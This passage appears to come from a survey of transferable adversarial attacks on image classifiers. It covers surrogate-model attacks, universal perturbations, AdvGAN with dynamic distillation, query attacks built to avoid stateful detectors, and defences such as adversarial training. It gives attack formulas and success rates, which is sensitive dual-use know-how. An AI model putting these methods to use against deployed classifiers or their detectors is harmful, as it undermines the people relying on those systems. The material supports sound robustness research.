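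**Shared directions.** *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) measured how many independent directions lead to an error and how many of them two models share. Suppose a model is roughly linear near an image, and a step along its gradient reaches the decision boundary after using a fraction α of the budget. A full-budget step in another direction also reaches the boundary if at least α of its length points along the gradient. At most 1/α² mutually perpendicular directions can meet this condition, which gives 25 directions if the gradient step needs a fifth of the budget.

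For two simple MNIST networks, Tramèr and colleagues found an average of 44 such directions on the surrogate, of which 25 also fooled the victim. Random mixtures of the surrogate's directions fooled the victim 89% of the time. With convolutional networks, which are closer to real image classifiers, they found only 15 directions, and about two transferred. The 25 shared dimensions reported in the paper's abstract therefore come from an especially favourable pair of networks.

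Tramèr and colleagues measured the distance between two models' decision boundaries. In adversarial directions, an undefended network's boundary was 1.64 away from the original digit on average, and another network's boundary was only 0.32 from the first. A perturbation of length 5 would usually cross both. If transfer depends on the boundaries being this close, it should improve as perturbations grow beyond the minimum, which agrees with the results of Szegedy and colleagues. It should also fail when two models' boundaries lie in different places. They constructed a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples did not transfer between linear and quadratic classifiers, although both were accurate and easy to fool directly. So although transfer is common, two models can both lack robustness without sharing adversarial examples.

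Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that attacks transfer between models because of patterns in the data. These patterns, which they call non-robust features, predict an image's label well, but people cannot interpret them and small changes can reverse them. Models trained on similar data learn many of the same features, so reversing them to attack one model also affects the others.

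This implies that if an attacker alters a picture of a dog until a model labels it "cat", the altered picture should contain real, useful evidence for "cat". The researchers tested this by training new models on such pictures, using the labels the attack had produced. Nearly all of these labels looked wrong to a person, but the models still classified ordinary test pictures far better than chance.

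*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) disputes the sharp division between robust and non-robust features. It argues that non-robust features rest on the same underlying patterns as more robust ones, and it uses this connection to make targeted adversarial examples that transfer well.

**Aligned gradients.** Demontis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, describe the conditions for transfer in terms that a researcher can measure on any pair of models. If the attacker moves a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, the victim's loss changes by roughly

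ε · ‖∇L_victim‖ · cos φ

where φ is the angle between the two models' gradients. Transfer should be strong if the gradients point in similar directions and the victim's gradient is large. Demontis and colleagues link the size of the gradient to the victim's complexity. A related finding by Wu and colleagues, summarised in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020), is that transfer is higher for models with similar designs, lower capacity and high accuracy.

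Papernot and colleagues had also observed that their substitutes' gradients correlated with the victims' gradients. In another test, they attacked models protected by defensive distillation, an early defence that shrinks a model's gradients around its training examples. The formula therefore predicts little damage, but it holds only for very small steps. Attacks from a substitute succeeded because their steps were large enough to leave the region where the gradients were small.

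These explanations are largely compatible. Shared features would give two models similar gradients and nearby boundaries, and Tramèr et al. and Demontis et al. measured that similarity.

### Better attacks on the same surrogate

An attacker who never queries the victim cannot make the surrogate a closer copy of it, but can change how they attack the surrogate. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) reviewed more than a hundred such methods and tested many of them under the same conditions. They made adversarial examples from 1,000 ImageNet-style pictures with a perturbation budget of 16/255, usually using the convolutional network ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The victims included three other convolutional networks and four vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Untargeted attacks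 ran for ten steps.

The averages below leave out ResNet-50, which the benchmark's own averages include even though it is the surrogate.

| Attack | Main idea | Success on ResNet-50 | Three other convolutional networks | Four transformers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | One step | 49.2% | 45.2% | 16.0% |
| I-FGSM | Ten small steps | 99.6% | 29.3% | 12.3% |
| MI-FGSM | Momentum | 99.9% | 49.6% | 22.8% |
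| DIM | Random resizing and padding | 98.7% | 64.8% | 40.5% |
| BFA | Intermediate features | 98.4% | 90.4% | 73.5% |
| MEF | Loss that stays high nearby | 99.3% | 93.6% | 81.6% |
| OPS | Many transformations and random changes | 99.8% | 98.7% | 94.8% |

I-FGSM is PGD started from the original image. It fools the surrogate almost every time but transfers worse than a single-step attack, because repeated steps exploit details that only the surrogate has. The other methods try to prevent this overfitting.

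**Momentum** carries over part of the previous directions into each step:

gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + ∇L(xₜ) / ‖∇L(xₜ)‖₁

The attacker then moves each pixel according to the sign of gₜ₊₁. The factor μ sets how much of the earlier gradients to keep. Directions that recur from step to step accumulate, while those that keep reversing cancel out. This change adds almost no computation and nearly doubles the success rate on transformers.

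**Input variation** computes gradients on altered copies of the current image. DIM randomly resizes the image and pads it to a fixed size. Other methods shift the image, change its brightness, shuffle blocks of it or mix in another image. A perturbation that works on all these versions depends less on the surrogate's response to one particular arrangement of pixels. OPS combines many transformations with random perturbations and had the highest average success of the untargeted attacks in the benchmark.

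Some attacks target **intermediate features** instead of the final label. The attacker picks a middle layer of the surrogate and alters the image to push that layer's activations away from those of the original. Different models' middle layers have more in common than their final layers, but the choice of activations matters a lot, and some feature attacks did no better than momentum-based attacks. BFA is designed to separate features that only the surrogate uses from those that other models probably share.

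MEF looks for a region where the surrogate's loss stays high in every direction. Another model's loss surface will have a slightly different shape, so an adversarial example on a broad plateau is more likely to transfer than one on a narrow peak.

The table compares success but not efficiency. Wang and colleagues note that many recent attacks average gradients over several copies of an image at each step, and they recommend that researchers report the extra computation, though their own results omit it. They also found that several newer gradient attacks did worse than VMI-FGSM, an older method, because their inventors had compared them only with weak alternatives.

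The comparison in *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem. The attack, LTA, encodes the picture with the autoencoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and optimises the code instead of the pixels. The decoded changes are smooth and spread over larger areas. From ResNet-50, LTA succeeded on 86.5% of pictures across the same four transformers, compared with 72.8% for BFA, the best of its seven competitors on these victims. BFA scored 73.5% in Wang's benchmark, so the two sets of figures are roughly comparable, but the competitors did not include OPS, which scored 94.8% in that benchmark. LTA also penalises changes beyond 16/255 without clipping them, so they can exceed that limit. It runs 150 steps with four transformed copies in each, or 600 evaluations of the surrogate per picture.

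### Several surrogates at once

Liu and colleagues proposed in 2016 to fool several surrogates at once by averaging their predicted probabilities. A weakness found in only one surrogate contributes little to the average. Dong and colleagues later averaged the models' raw scores or their losses instead. Attackers have since used such ensembles against closed multimodal models.

Wang and colleagues tested the original ensemble method with four convolutional surrogates. Its untargeted success on the four transformers averaged 54.4%, compared with 22.8% for MI-FGSM with ResNet-50 as the only surrogate. A more recent version, MBA, which samples many variants of a surrogate, reached 71%. But OPS and MEF did better with a single surrogate, so improving the attack can help more than adding surrogates.

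Liu and colleagues had also found that untargeted examples transferred easily, while targeted ones almost never kept the intended label unless the attacker used an ensemble. But in the 2026 benchmark, targeted examples made with an ensemble succeeded on about 99% of pictures for three of the convolutional networks, which were presumably among the surrogates, and on only 0.6% for the transformers. A targeted example transfers only if changing the picture in the same direction leads both models to the same wrong label.

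Input variation has considerably narrowed the gap between targeted and untargeted success. L2T learns which combination of transformations to use at each step. With ResNet-50 as its only substitute model, it averaged 73.7% targeted success on the transformers, close to its 79.6% untargeted success, though the targeted attack ran for 300 steps and the untargeted attack for ten. L2T was designed for untargeted attacks, but its overall targeted average was higher than that of any specialised targeted method in the benchmark.

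### Robust models as surrogates

Adversarial training shows a model adversarial examples with their correct labels while it learns. The usual formulation is

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner part searches for the most harmful change within the budget, and the outer part adjusts the parameters θ to reduce the resulting loss. E is the average over the training data.

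Awad and colleagues trained 36 network designs in this way to find out whether defended models also make better surrogates. For the transfer tests, they used four small designs as surrogates and eight larger ones as victims, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. Their attack, MIG, combines momentum with gradients averaged over 20 brightness levels, and takes about seven times as long as PGD with 20 steps.

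Robust surrogates were modestly more effective than ordinary ones against ordinary victims, and much more effective against robust victims. Adversarially trained victims had 48.09% accuracy under attacks from ordinary surrogates, but only 13.16% under attacks from robust ones. When surrogate and victim were both robust convolutional networks, the victim's accuracy fell to 9.02%.

To explain this, Awad and colleagues compared which pixels most influenced each model. In a picture of an ostrich, the ordinary network relied on feather texture and patches of background, while its robust version relied on the head, body and legs. If robust models tend to rely on the same large, recognisable features, an attack that disrupts those features should work on many models. This fits the view that adversarial examples exploit features that models share, but a few attribution maps cannot establish the cause.

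The size of the effect may depend on how weakly the models were defended. Awad and colleagues trained them with a perturbation budget of 2/255 and attacked them with 16/255, eight times as much. At 5/255, the white-box version of MIG already reduced the robust DenseNet-121's accuracy to 16.63%. Models trained with larger budgets might withstand attacks generated on other robust models much better.

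### Defending against transferred examples

Papernot and colleagues found that adversarial training stopped their attack only if the training perturbations were large enough. They trained local MNIST classifiers with FGSM examples and attacked them with a perturbation of 0.3. A classifier trained at 0.15 misclassified 10.12% of examples made on its own gradients but 38.54% of those made on a substitute, so the black-box attack worked better than the white-box one. The training had mostly made the gradients around each digit less useful to an attacker without moving the decision boundary far enough, an effect called gradient masking. A classifier trained at 0.3 misclassified only 1.31% of the substitute's examples, but 10.30% when the attack perturbation was raised to 0.4.

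Tramèr and colleagues measured the same weakness as a distance. Adversarial training increased the distance between the surrogate's boundary and the victim's from 0.32 to 0.63. Adding the 1.64 needed to fool the surrogate gives 2.27, less than half of their perturbation length of 5. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016), which extended adversarial training to ImageNet, offers some reassurance because it found that the adversarial examples hardest to resist through training were also less likely to transfer. However, that finding predates the use of momentum and input variation to make iterative attacks transfer.

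Tramèr and several colleagues developed ensemble adversarial training from this work. It adds adversarial examples made on other, fixed models to the training set. Distorting the trained model's own gradients does not weaken these examples, so training has to move the decision boundary. The method made models more robust to the transfer attacks of the time, and one of these models won the first round of a 2017 competition for defences. More elaborate transfer attacks later reduced the accuracy of models trained this way considerably.

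In the 2026 benchmark, a defence's apparent strength depended heavily on the attack. Against DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image generator, MI-FGSM succeeded on 13.3% of pictures and OPS on 88.9%. Against the benchmark's adversarially trained victim, I-FGSM scored 39.7%, but most of those pictures were probably ones that the model misclassifies even without an attack, since other weak attacks scored almost the same and nearly all the targeted attacks scored below 1%. The strongest attack on this victim was DRA, which fine-tunes the surrogate before attacking it and reached 70.8%.

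The main drawback of adversarial training is that the model misclassifies more unaltered pictures. Most of Awad's robust models classified only 57% to 69% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly. PubDef (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) reduces this loss of accuracy by defending only against attackers who use publicly available models as surrogates. It trains the victim on attacks from a small selection of these models. On ImageNet, PubDef kept 62% accuracy under the strongest transfer attack tested, compared with 36% for the best conventional adversarially trained model. Its accuracy on unaltered pictures was 78%, only two points below that of an undefended model. PubDef is not designed to stop an attacker who trains a private substitute on the victim's outputs, as Papernot and colleagues did.

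## AdvGAN: a network that produces the attack in one pass

The transfer attacks described so far run a separate optimisation on the surrogate for every picture. An attacker can do most of this work in advance by computing a universal perturbation or training an attack generator. AdvGAN is one such generator, and its black-box version uses the victim's outputs during training, before the attack begins.

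### One perturbation for every picture

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation v that meets two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ε

P[ f(x + v) ≠ f(x) ] ≥ r

The first condition keeps v within the perturbation budget. The second requires v to change the victim's label on at least a share r of natural images, for example 80%. To build v, the attacker works through a collection of pictures:

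1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take the next picture x. If adding v already changes its label, move on.
3. Otherwise, find the smallest extra change Δv that pushes x + v across the decision boundary.
4. Add Δv to v, and bring the result back within the budget if it is now too large.
5. Go through the collection again until v changes the label on a share r of the pictures.

Step 3 uses the network's gradients, so a black-box attacker has to run the loop on a surrogate.

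Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet training pictures and let each colour value change by up to 10/255. On 50,000 new pictures, the perturbations changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels, depending on which of six networks they were built for. This share, called the fooling rate, differs slightly from the success rate because it also counts label changes on pictures the network had already misclassified. A perturbation built from only 500 pictures, half the number of ImageNet classes, still changed more than 30% of the labels on the GoogLeNet network.

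The perturbations also transferred to networks other than the one they were built for, with fooling rates from 39.2% to 74.0%. The best choice of surrogate was not obvious in advance. Perturbations built on VGG-16 or VGG-19 fooled every other network on more than half the pictures, while the one built on GoogLeNet never exceeded 46.2% on another network. An attacker who relies on this transfer sends no queries and alters each picture with a single addition.

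One pattern works on surprisingly many pictures, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues explain this by the shape of the decision boundary. They computed the direction of the shortest path to the boundary for many pictures and found that most of these directions lie in a small subspace of all possible directions. A random perturbation of length 2,000 fooled CaffeNet on 10% of pictures. A random perturbation of the same length from a 100-dimensional subspace fooled it on 38%, and the perturbation built by the loop fooled it on about 85%. Many pictures share these directions within a single model, whereas Tramèr and colleagues had counted the directions that two models share around a single digit.

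### What a fixed pattern gives up

A perturbation tailored to one picture can be far smaller than a universal one. According to Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, a random perturbation needs a length of about 20,000 to fool a network on a typical ImageNet picture, which is roughly √d times the length of the smallest adversarial change, where d is the number of input values. With d around 150,000, the smallest change has a length of about 50, one fortieth of what they allowed for the universal perturbation.

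A fixed pattern also succeeds less often at the same size, but the loss depends on the victim and the goal. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017), in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, trained networks to produce both kinds of perturbation, with a limit of 10/255 per value:

| Victim and goal | One pattern for all pictures | A new pattern for each picture |
|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, targeted | 52.0% | 89.1% |
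| Inception-v3, untargeted | 82.7% | 98.3% |
| VGG-19, untargeted | 80.1% | 84.1% |
| VGG-16, untargeted | 83.7% | 80.8% |

The targeted figures are averages over ten target labels. A targeted attack has to move every picture towards the same label, and a fixed pattern can't adjust for how far each picture starts from that label. The untargeted results on VGG-16 are odd, because a network that takes the picture as input could still output the best fixed pattern every time, so it should never do worse than that pattern. Its training must have failed to find the best solution. Poursaeed and colleagues noticed that their untargeted networks had learned to produce simple patterns that worked for most pictures.

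A defender can also prepare for a pattern that never changes. *Defense against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) describes a network that removes the pattern before the picture reaches the classifier, and a detector that checks the removed part for signs of an attack. Retraining the classifier gave mixed results at first. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained VGG-F further on pictures with universal perturbations, the fooling rate of a newly computed perturbation fell from 93.7% to 76.2%, but it rose to 80.0% after a second round. *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020) reports that by 2019 other researchers had found adversarial training surprisingly effective against such perturbations.

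### Learning the pattern from the victim's answers

An attacker without a surrogate can learn a universal perturbation by querying the victim. In *You Only Query Once*, Willmott, Sahu and colleagues (2021) queried the victim with each picture only once or twice before discarding it, which avoided the long series of near-identical pictures that stateful detectors look for.

Both of their methods search for a small tile and repeat it across the image. For ImageNet, the tile was 3 × 3 or 8 × 8 pixels, so the attacker had to find only 27 or 192 numbers instead of more than 100,000.

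The method estimates a gradient much as NES does, with two queries per picture, but for the tile instead of a single image. It tests each direction on a new batch of pictures, averages the slopes over the batch, and updates the tile after testing several directions.

With one query per picture, the attacker can't compare two versions of the same picture. Willmott and colleagues instead used CMA-ES, a search algorithm that draws random tiles, tests each on a different batch of pictures, and ranks them by the victim's loss. It then shifts its random draws towards the highest-ranked tiles. Rankings are useful because a tile's exact score depends partly on how easy its batch was to attack.

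The untargeted ImageNet attacks used 40,000 pictures and a budget of 12.75/255. Their success rates on pictures the victim had classified correctly were:

| Victim | One query per picture | Two queries per picture |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 67.45% | 71.45% |
| ResNet-101 | 60.95% | 64.62% |
| VGG-16 | 67.45% | 76.87% |
| DenseNet-161 | 72.39% | 64.08% |
| Inception-v3 | 21.95% | 45.77% |

The result for VGG-16 with two queries is close to the 78.3% that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues achieved with gradients, though they had a smaller budget. The attacker sends 40,000 or 80,000 queries while preparing the attack and none during it, but needs the victim's scores and correctly labelled pictures. A defender who knew of the method could perhaps look for the repeated tile instead of similar pictures.

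Targeted attacks took far more queries. Against ResNet-50, the two-query method reached 44% to 52% for three target labels after four million queries, although the paper's abstract gives 66%. The one-query method reached 21% for a single label after 40 million queries. Willmott and colleagues mention only 14 million extra pictures, so they presumably queried some more than once. They concede that this many queries is impractical for a real attack.

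### The first attack generators

A generator replaces the fixed pattern with a function of the picture. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained a network g to minimise

β · L_X(g(x), x) + L_Y(f(g(x)), f(x))

over many pictures x. The first term grows as the altered picture moves away from the original. The second grows as the victim's scores move away from a desired list, in which the target label comes first and all other labels keep their original order. A smaller β allows larger changes and more successes. On MNIST, reducing β from 0.01 to 0.001 raised one generator's success from 69.1% to 95.9%, but also made the digits harder to recognise.

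Training changes only the generator g, but the attacker needs the victim's gradients to work out how to change it. After training, g runs on any picture without the victim. Baluja and Fischer trained a separate generator for each target label, which took hours for a large ImageNet classifier.

The generators worked poorly against other victims. One that succeeded on 82.5% of digits against the network it was trained against succeeded on only 7.7% to 28.9% against four others. The rate was 15.7% even for the one that differed from the original network only in its random starting weights. Training a generator against three networks at once raised its success on the remaining two to 34.7% and 64.1%.

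On ImageNet, generators that rebuilt the whole picture made the classifier return the target label on 56.6% to 92.1% of pictures, depending on the label. For generators that output only a perturbation to add to the picture, the rate ranged from zero for "volcano" to 85.6% for "zebra". Baluja and Fischer wanted to tailor each change to its picture, but most of the perturbation generators learned to ignore their input and add what was nearly a universal perturbation, the same pattern every time, such as a faint soccer ball in one corner.

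Their loss discourages large changes without setting a limit. Poursaeed and colleagues added one by multiplying the generator's output G(x) by

min(1, ε / ‖G(x)‖)

which leaves small perturbations alone and scales larger ones down to the budget. They also used the generator to make universal perturbations, by feeding it one fixed pattern of random noise instead of a picture. These did better than those of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues in most comparisons, but on ResNet-152 the older loop was ahead by 88.5% to 79.5%.

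### The three parts of AdvGAN

*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) bases its attack on a generative adversarial network, or GAN, which consists of two networks trained against each other. The generator produces images, and the discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. As the discriminator improves, the generator has to produce more convincing images. The "adversarial" in GAN refers to this contest, not to attacks on a classifier.

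AdvGAN adds a classifier f to a GAN's generator G and discriminator D. The generator takes a picture x and outputs a perturbation G(x). The altered picture x + G(x) goes to both the discriminator and the classifier, which is either the victim or a local copy of it. Training uses three losses.

The attack loss is small when the classifier gives the target label t:

L_adv = E[ ℓ_f(x + G(x), t) ]

E is the average over the training pictures. For ℓ_f, Xiao and colleagues used the highest score of any other label minus the score of the target, with a floor of zero. This loss is zero once the target label leads, so it doesn't train G to increase the lead.

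The realism loss comes from the GAN:

L_GAN = E[ log D(x) ] + E[ log(1 − D(x + G(x))) ]

D outputs the probability that a picture is unaltered. D is trained to increase L_GAN, while G is trained to decrease it. If D gives an altered picture a probability of 0.1, the second term is log 0.9, or about −0.1. If G improves until D gives the altered picture 0.9, the term falls to log 0.1, or about −2.3. In practice, Xiao and colleagues used a variant with squared errors, which trains more stably.

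The size penalty applies only to perturbations longer than a chosen limit c:

L_hinge = E[ max(0, ‖G(x)‖₂ − c) ]

The generator minimises the weighted sum

L = L_adv + α · L_GAN + β · L_hinge

where α and β set the importance of realism and size. In the tests, Xiao and colleagues also limited the change to each value, to 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

The discriminator improved the attack as well as the appearance of the pictures. With all three losses and access to the victim's gradients during training, AdvGAN succeeded on 98.3% of MNIST digits. It succeeded on 91.1% without the discriminator, and on 86.2% with a plain length penalty similar to that of Baluja and Fischer. This is a little surprising, since the realism loss is an extra constraint on the generator. Poursaeed and colleagues had tried a discriminator for universal perturbations and dropped it because the results were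 worse, so the benefit of a discriminator may depend on the task.

Xiao and colleagues call this first version "semi-whitebox" because the attacker needs the victim's gradients to train the generator but not to use it. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2019) calls the same situation "semi-white" or "gray-box", though NIST uses "gray-box" differently.

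### Static and dynamic distillation

In the black-box version, the classifier f is a local copy of the victim b, trained to reproduce b's outputs. This training is called distillation, and Xiao and colleagues compared two ways of doing it.

In static distillation, the attacker sends a set of ordinary pictures to the victim, records the outputs, and trains the copy to minimise

E[ H(f(x), b(x)) ]

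H is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the copy's output matches the victim's. The attacker then trains the generator against the finished copy.

Dynamic distillation trains the copy and the generator in turn:

1. Hold the copy fixed, and train the generator and discriminator against it with the full loss L.
2. Hold the generator fixed, and use it to make adversarial examples x + G(x). Send these to the victim and record its outputs.
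3. Train the copy on these outputs as well as on those for the original pictures, which means minimising E[ H(f(x), b(x)) ] + E[ H(f(x + G(x)), b(x + G(x))) ].
4. Return to step 1 with the updated copy.

The training alternates because a copy trained only on ordinary pictures may match the victim's labels on those pictures but not on altered ones. The generator is trained to produce inputs that the copy gets wrong, so it tends to find these mismatches. Suppose it finds a change that makes the copy label a frog as a truck, while the victim still labels it a frog. In static distillation, nothing corrects the copy's mistake, and the generator keeps using a change that doesn't work on the victim. In dynamic distillation, the victim's answer "frog" becomes training data for the copy. The copy stops making that mistake, and the generator has to find a change that works on the improved copy, which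 is more likely to work on the victim too.

The results show how much this matters:

| Victim | Static distillation | Dynamic distillation |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST, model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| MNIST, model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet-34 | 13.3% | 81.8% |

Xiao and colleagues summarise this as more than 90% on MNIST and 80% on CIFAR-10, compared with 30% and 10% for static distillation. The 30% is the worst of three MNIST results. Static distillation did much better against model C, probably because the copy had the same design as C. Dynamic distillation nearly eliminated this dependence on the copy's design, which had also strongly affected Papernot and colleagues' substitutes.

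Papernot and colleagues also queried the victim about artificial images, but they chose these to explore its decision boundary and created the attacks later. AdvGAN's queries are early versions of the attack itself. Xiao and colleagues say that their method therefore does not depend on transfer. This seems too strong, because the generator still learns only from the copy's gradients, and its examples still have to fool the victim, a different network. With dynamic distillation, however, the attacker keeps checking whether the examples succeed and corrects the copy when they don't.

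### Queries and speed

The black-box version of AdvGAN queries the victim throughout training. Once trained, the generator alters each new picture in one pass, without gradients or further queries, so all the queries are preparation queries. Xiao and colleagues don't report how many they sent. An attacker who used 10,000 pictures and queried an altered version of each in 50 rounds would send 500,000 queries, plus 10,000 for the originals. Sending that many makes sense only for someone with many pictures to attack.

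Those queries might also reveal the attack. If the attacker reuses the same pictures in each round, the victim receives many slightly different versions of each one. A stateful detector with a long enough memory could flag this pattern, even if the attacker mixes the pictures together. Willmott and colleagues avoid the problem by discarding each picture after one or two queries.

Once trained, AdvGAN produced 1,000 adversarial examples in less than 0.01 seconds. FGSM took 0.06 seconds, and an attack that optimises each example separately took more than three hours, or about 11 seconds per example. AdvGAN's time excludes training the generator.

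The three-hour attack is especially slow, so comparing AdvGAN with it exaggerates AdvGAN's advantage over iterative attacks in general. If one FGSM step takes 0.06 seconds for 1,000 pictures, 40 steps of PGD should take about 2.4 seconds. An attacker who has already distilled a copy could run PGD on it at that speed. AdvGAN would still be more than 200 times faster, but 2.4 milliseconds per picture is fast enough for many purposes.

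Poursaeed and colleagues measured 0.28 milliseconds per picture for attacks on Inception-v3, using a 2017 graphics card. For street scenes of 1,024 × 512 pixels, their generators took 133 or 336 milliseconds, depending on the design. Both times are longer than the 33 milliseconds between frames in a video recorded at 30 frames per second. The street scenes have only about six times as many pixels, so image size alone can't explain the several-hundredfold difference. The shorter time may be an average over a large batch of pictures, which an attacker working on live video would not have.

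### Defended victims and untested cases

Xiao and colleagues tested AdvGAN against three forms of adversarial training. They assumed that the attacker did not know about the defence, so they trained the generator on an undefended model and then applied its examples to a defended version. In the black-box tests, the success rates were:

| Defence | MNIST, AdvGAN | MNIST, FGSM | CIFAR-10, AdvGAN | CIFAR-10, FGSM |
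|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training with FGSM examples | 11.5% | 3.1% | 15.96% | 13.58% |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 10.3% | 2.5% | 12.47% | 10.49% |
| Training with PGD examples | 12.2% | 2.4% | 24.28% | 22.96% |

AdvGAN did better than FGSM in every comparison, but all three defences stopped most of its attacks. The advantage on CIFAR-10 is small, and some of its apparent successes there may be pictures that the defended models misclassify even without an attack. The comparison also favours AdvGAN, because its copy of the victim learned from the undefended version, while the FGSM examples came from a separately trained model.

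A real attacker would send its queries to the defended model, so the copy would learn some of the defence's effects. These tests don't measure how well dynamic distillation would work in that case.

AdvGAN also placed first among the black-box attacks in the *mnist challenge*, a public competition to fool a robust digit classifier trained by Mądry and colleagues, though it reduced the classifier's accuracy only to 92.76%. With white-box access during training, it reduced the accuracy of the competition's public model to 88.93%, compared with 93.66% for PGD. The competition stopped accepting black-box entries in October 2017, before most query-based and transfer attacks existed.

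Nearly all the evidence for the black-box version comes from MNIST and CIFAR-10, which have very small images and ten labels each. A copy of an ImageNet classifier would have to reproduce the boundaries between 1,000 labels in much larger images, which would probably take many more queries.

Xiao and colleagues also attacked Inception-v3 with 100 larger pictures and succeeded on all of them, with changes of at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. When 50 people compared the originals with the altered versions, they chose the altered one as more realistic 49.4% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. But the generator had access to Inception-v3's gradients during training, so the test doesn't show whether dynamic distillation works on images of that size. The tests also covered only convolutional networks from 2017 or earlier, with no vision transformers or commercial services.

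These tests also don't measure how well AdvGAN would do against a model it had never queried. Its dynamic training fits the generator to one victim's answers, and Baluja and Fischer's results suggest that such a generator may fail even on a network with the same design. *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) and related work instead train generators to fool unseen victims.

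## Generators for victims and data never seen

AdvGAN's black-box version needs the victim's outputs during training. An attacker who cannot query the victim has to train a generator against a surrogate and rely on transfer. Since 2019, researchers have trained such generators with less and less: first without the kind of images the victim classifies, then without the victim's labels, and finally without a pretrained surrogate.

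### Trained on paintings, used on photographs

In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2019) trained generators on about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics or 10,000 chest X-rays, then used them to attack ImageNet photographs. They trained each generator against a pretrained classifier with fixed weights. The generator produced a complete altered image, which was then clipped to the perturbation budget.

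Their main innovation was a relative loss. Let aₖ be the surrogate's raw score for label k on the original picture, and a′ₖ its score on the altered one. The ordinary cross-entropy loss for the original label y uses only the altered picture:

−log( exp(a′_y) / Σₖ exp(a′ₖ) )

The relative loss replaces each score with its change:

−log( exp(a′_y − a_y) / Σₖ exp(a′ₖ − aₖ) )

The generator learns to increase this loss. The paintings need no true labels, so the surrogate's own top label can serve as y.

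Subtracting the original scores matters most for pictures that the surrogate classifies confidently. Suppose there are only two labels, with scores of 10 and 2, and the generator has not yet changed anything. The ordinary loss depends on the probability of the top label, which is 0.9997. Its slope with respect to that label's score is only −0.0003, so the generator learns almost nothing. The relative loss uses the changes in the scores, which are both zero, so each label gets a share of one half and the slope is −0.5. With 1,000 labels, the slope would be −0.999.

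Using the relative loss to train a generator on paintings against ResNet-152 raised its fooling rate on four other ImageNet classifiers by 7 to 9 percentage points. On VGG-16, for example, the rate rose from 79.21% to 86.95%.

Naseer and colleagues report that generators trained on paintings, cartoons or medical images reach fooling rates of about 99% with a perturbation budget of 10/255. Rates that high require an ImageNet classifier as the surrogate and a similar network as the victim. A generator trained on paintings against VGG-16 fooled VGG-19 on 98.97% of pictures but ResNet-152 on only 47.90%. Training on ImageNet photographs instead raised the ResNet-152 rate only to 52.64%, so the choice of surrogate mattered more than the choice of training pictures.

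A stricter test used ChexNet as the surrogate, a network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. The fooling rates on ImageNet photographs, again with a budget of 10/255, were:

| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 23.59% | 18.06% | 17.05% |
| Generator trained on X-rays | 40.81% | 22.00% | 20.53% |
| Generator trained on paintings | 47.12% | 31.52% | 29.00% |
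| Generator trained on comics | 48.47% | 33.69% | 31.81% |

On ResNet-50, the generator trained on X-rays raised the share of changed labels only four percentage points above that of random noise. DenseNet-121 was the hardest to fool even though ChexNet has the same design, so sharing a design helped little when the two models had learned different tasks. The paper's conclusion cites fooling rates of about 88% and 72% for this setting, but these come from tests with a budget of 32/255, where random noise alone fooled the three networks on 40% to 61% of pictures.

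With an ImageNet surrogate, the generator also beat the iterative transfer attacks of its time. Trained on paintings against Inception-v3, with a budget of 16/255, it fooled three other ordinary networks on 98.9% to 99.8% of pictures. TI-DIM, the best iterative competitor, reached 59.2% to 75.2% from the same surrogate.

### Disrupting features instead of labels

The relative loss still depends on the surrogate's labels. A victim that classifies aircraft by model has entirely different labels, so a generator trained to lower ImageNet scores may be of little use against it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) removed labels from the loss in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*. Their attacker has ImageNet and public classifiers trained on it but knows nothing about the victim's task.

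The method, BIA, feeds the original and altered pictures to the surrogate and compares the activations in a middle layer k:

L = cos( Fₖ(x), Fₖ(x′) )

The generator learns to reduce this cosine similarity. Like the iterative feature attacks, BIA relies on middle layers being more similar across models than final layers are. It extends this approach to models with different label sets.

Zhang and colleagues also tried two additions to BIA. The first, random normalisation, varies the brightness and contrast of the training pictures to imitate other collections, whose statistics can be very different. ImageNet pictures, for example, have about twice the contrast of those in SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The second, an attention map, averages all the feature maps of the chosen layer and gives more weight to areas where the average is high. A single feature map may respond to the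 background, but the average usually highlights the object.

They tested BIA on four general tasks (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and SVHN) and on nine classifiers that distinguish species of birds or models of cars and aircraft. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and a budget of 10/255, the victims' average accuracy was:

| Attack | General tasks | Birds, cars and aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.42% | 90.85% |
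| PGD | 74.16% | 84.30% |
| Generator with relative loss | 65.97% | 69.94% |
| BIA | 59.94% | 51.07% |
| BIA with random normalisation | 57.30% | 43.17% |
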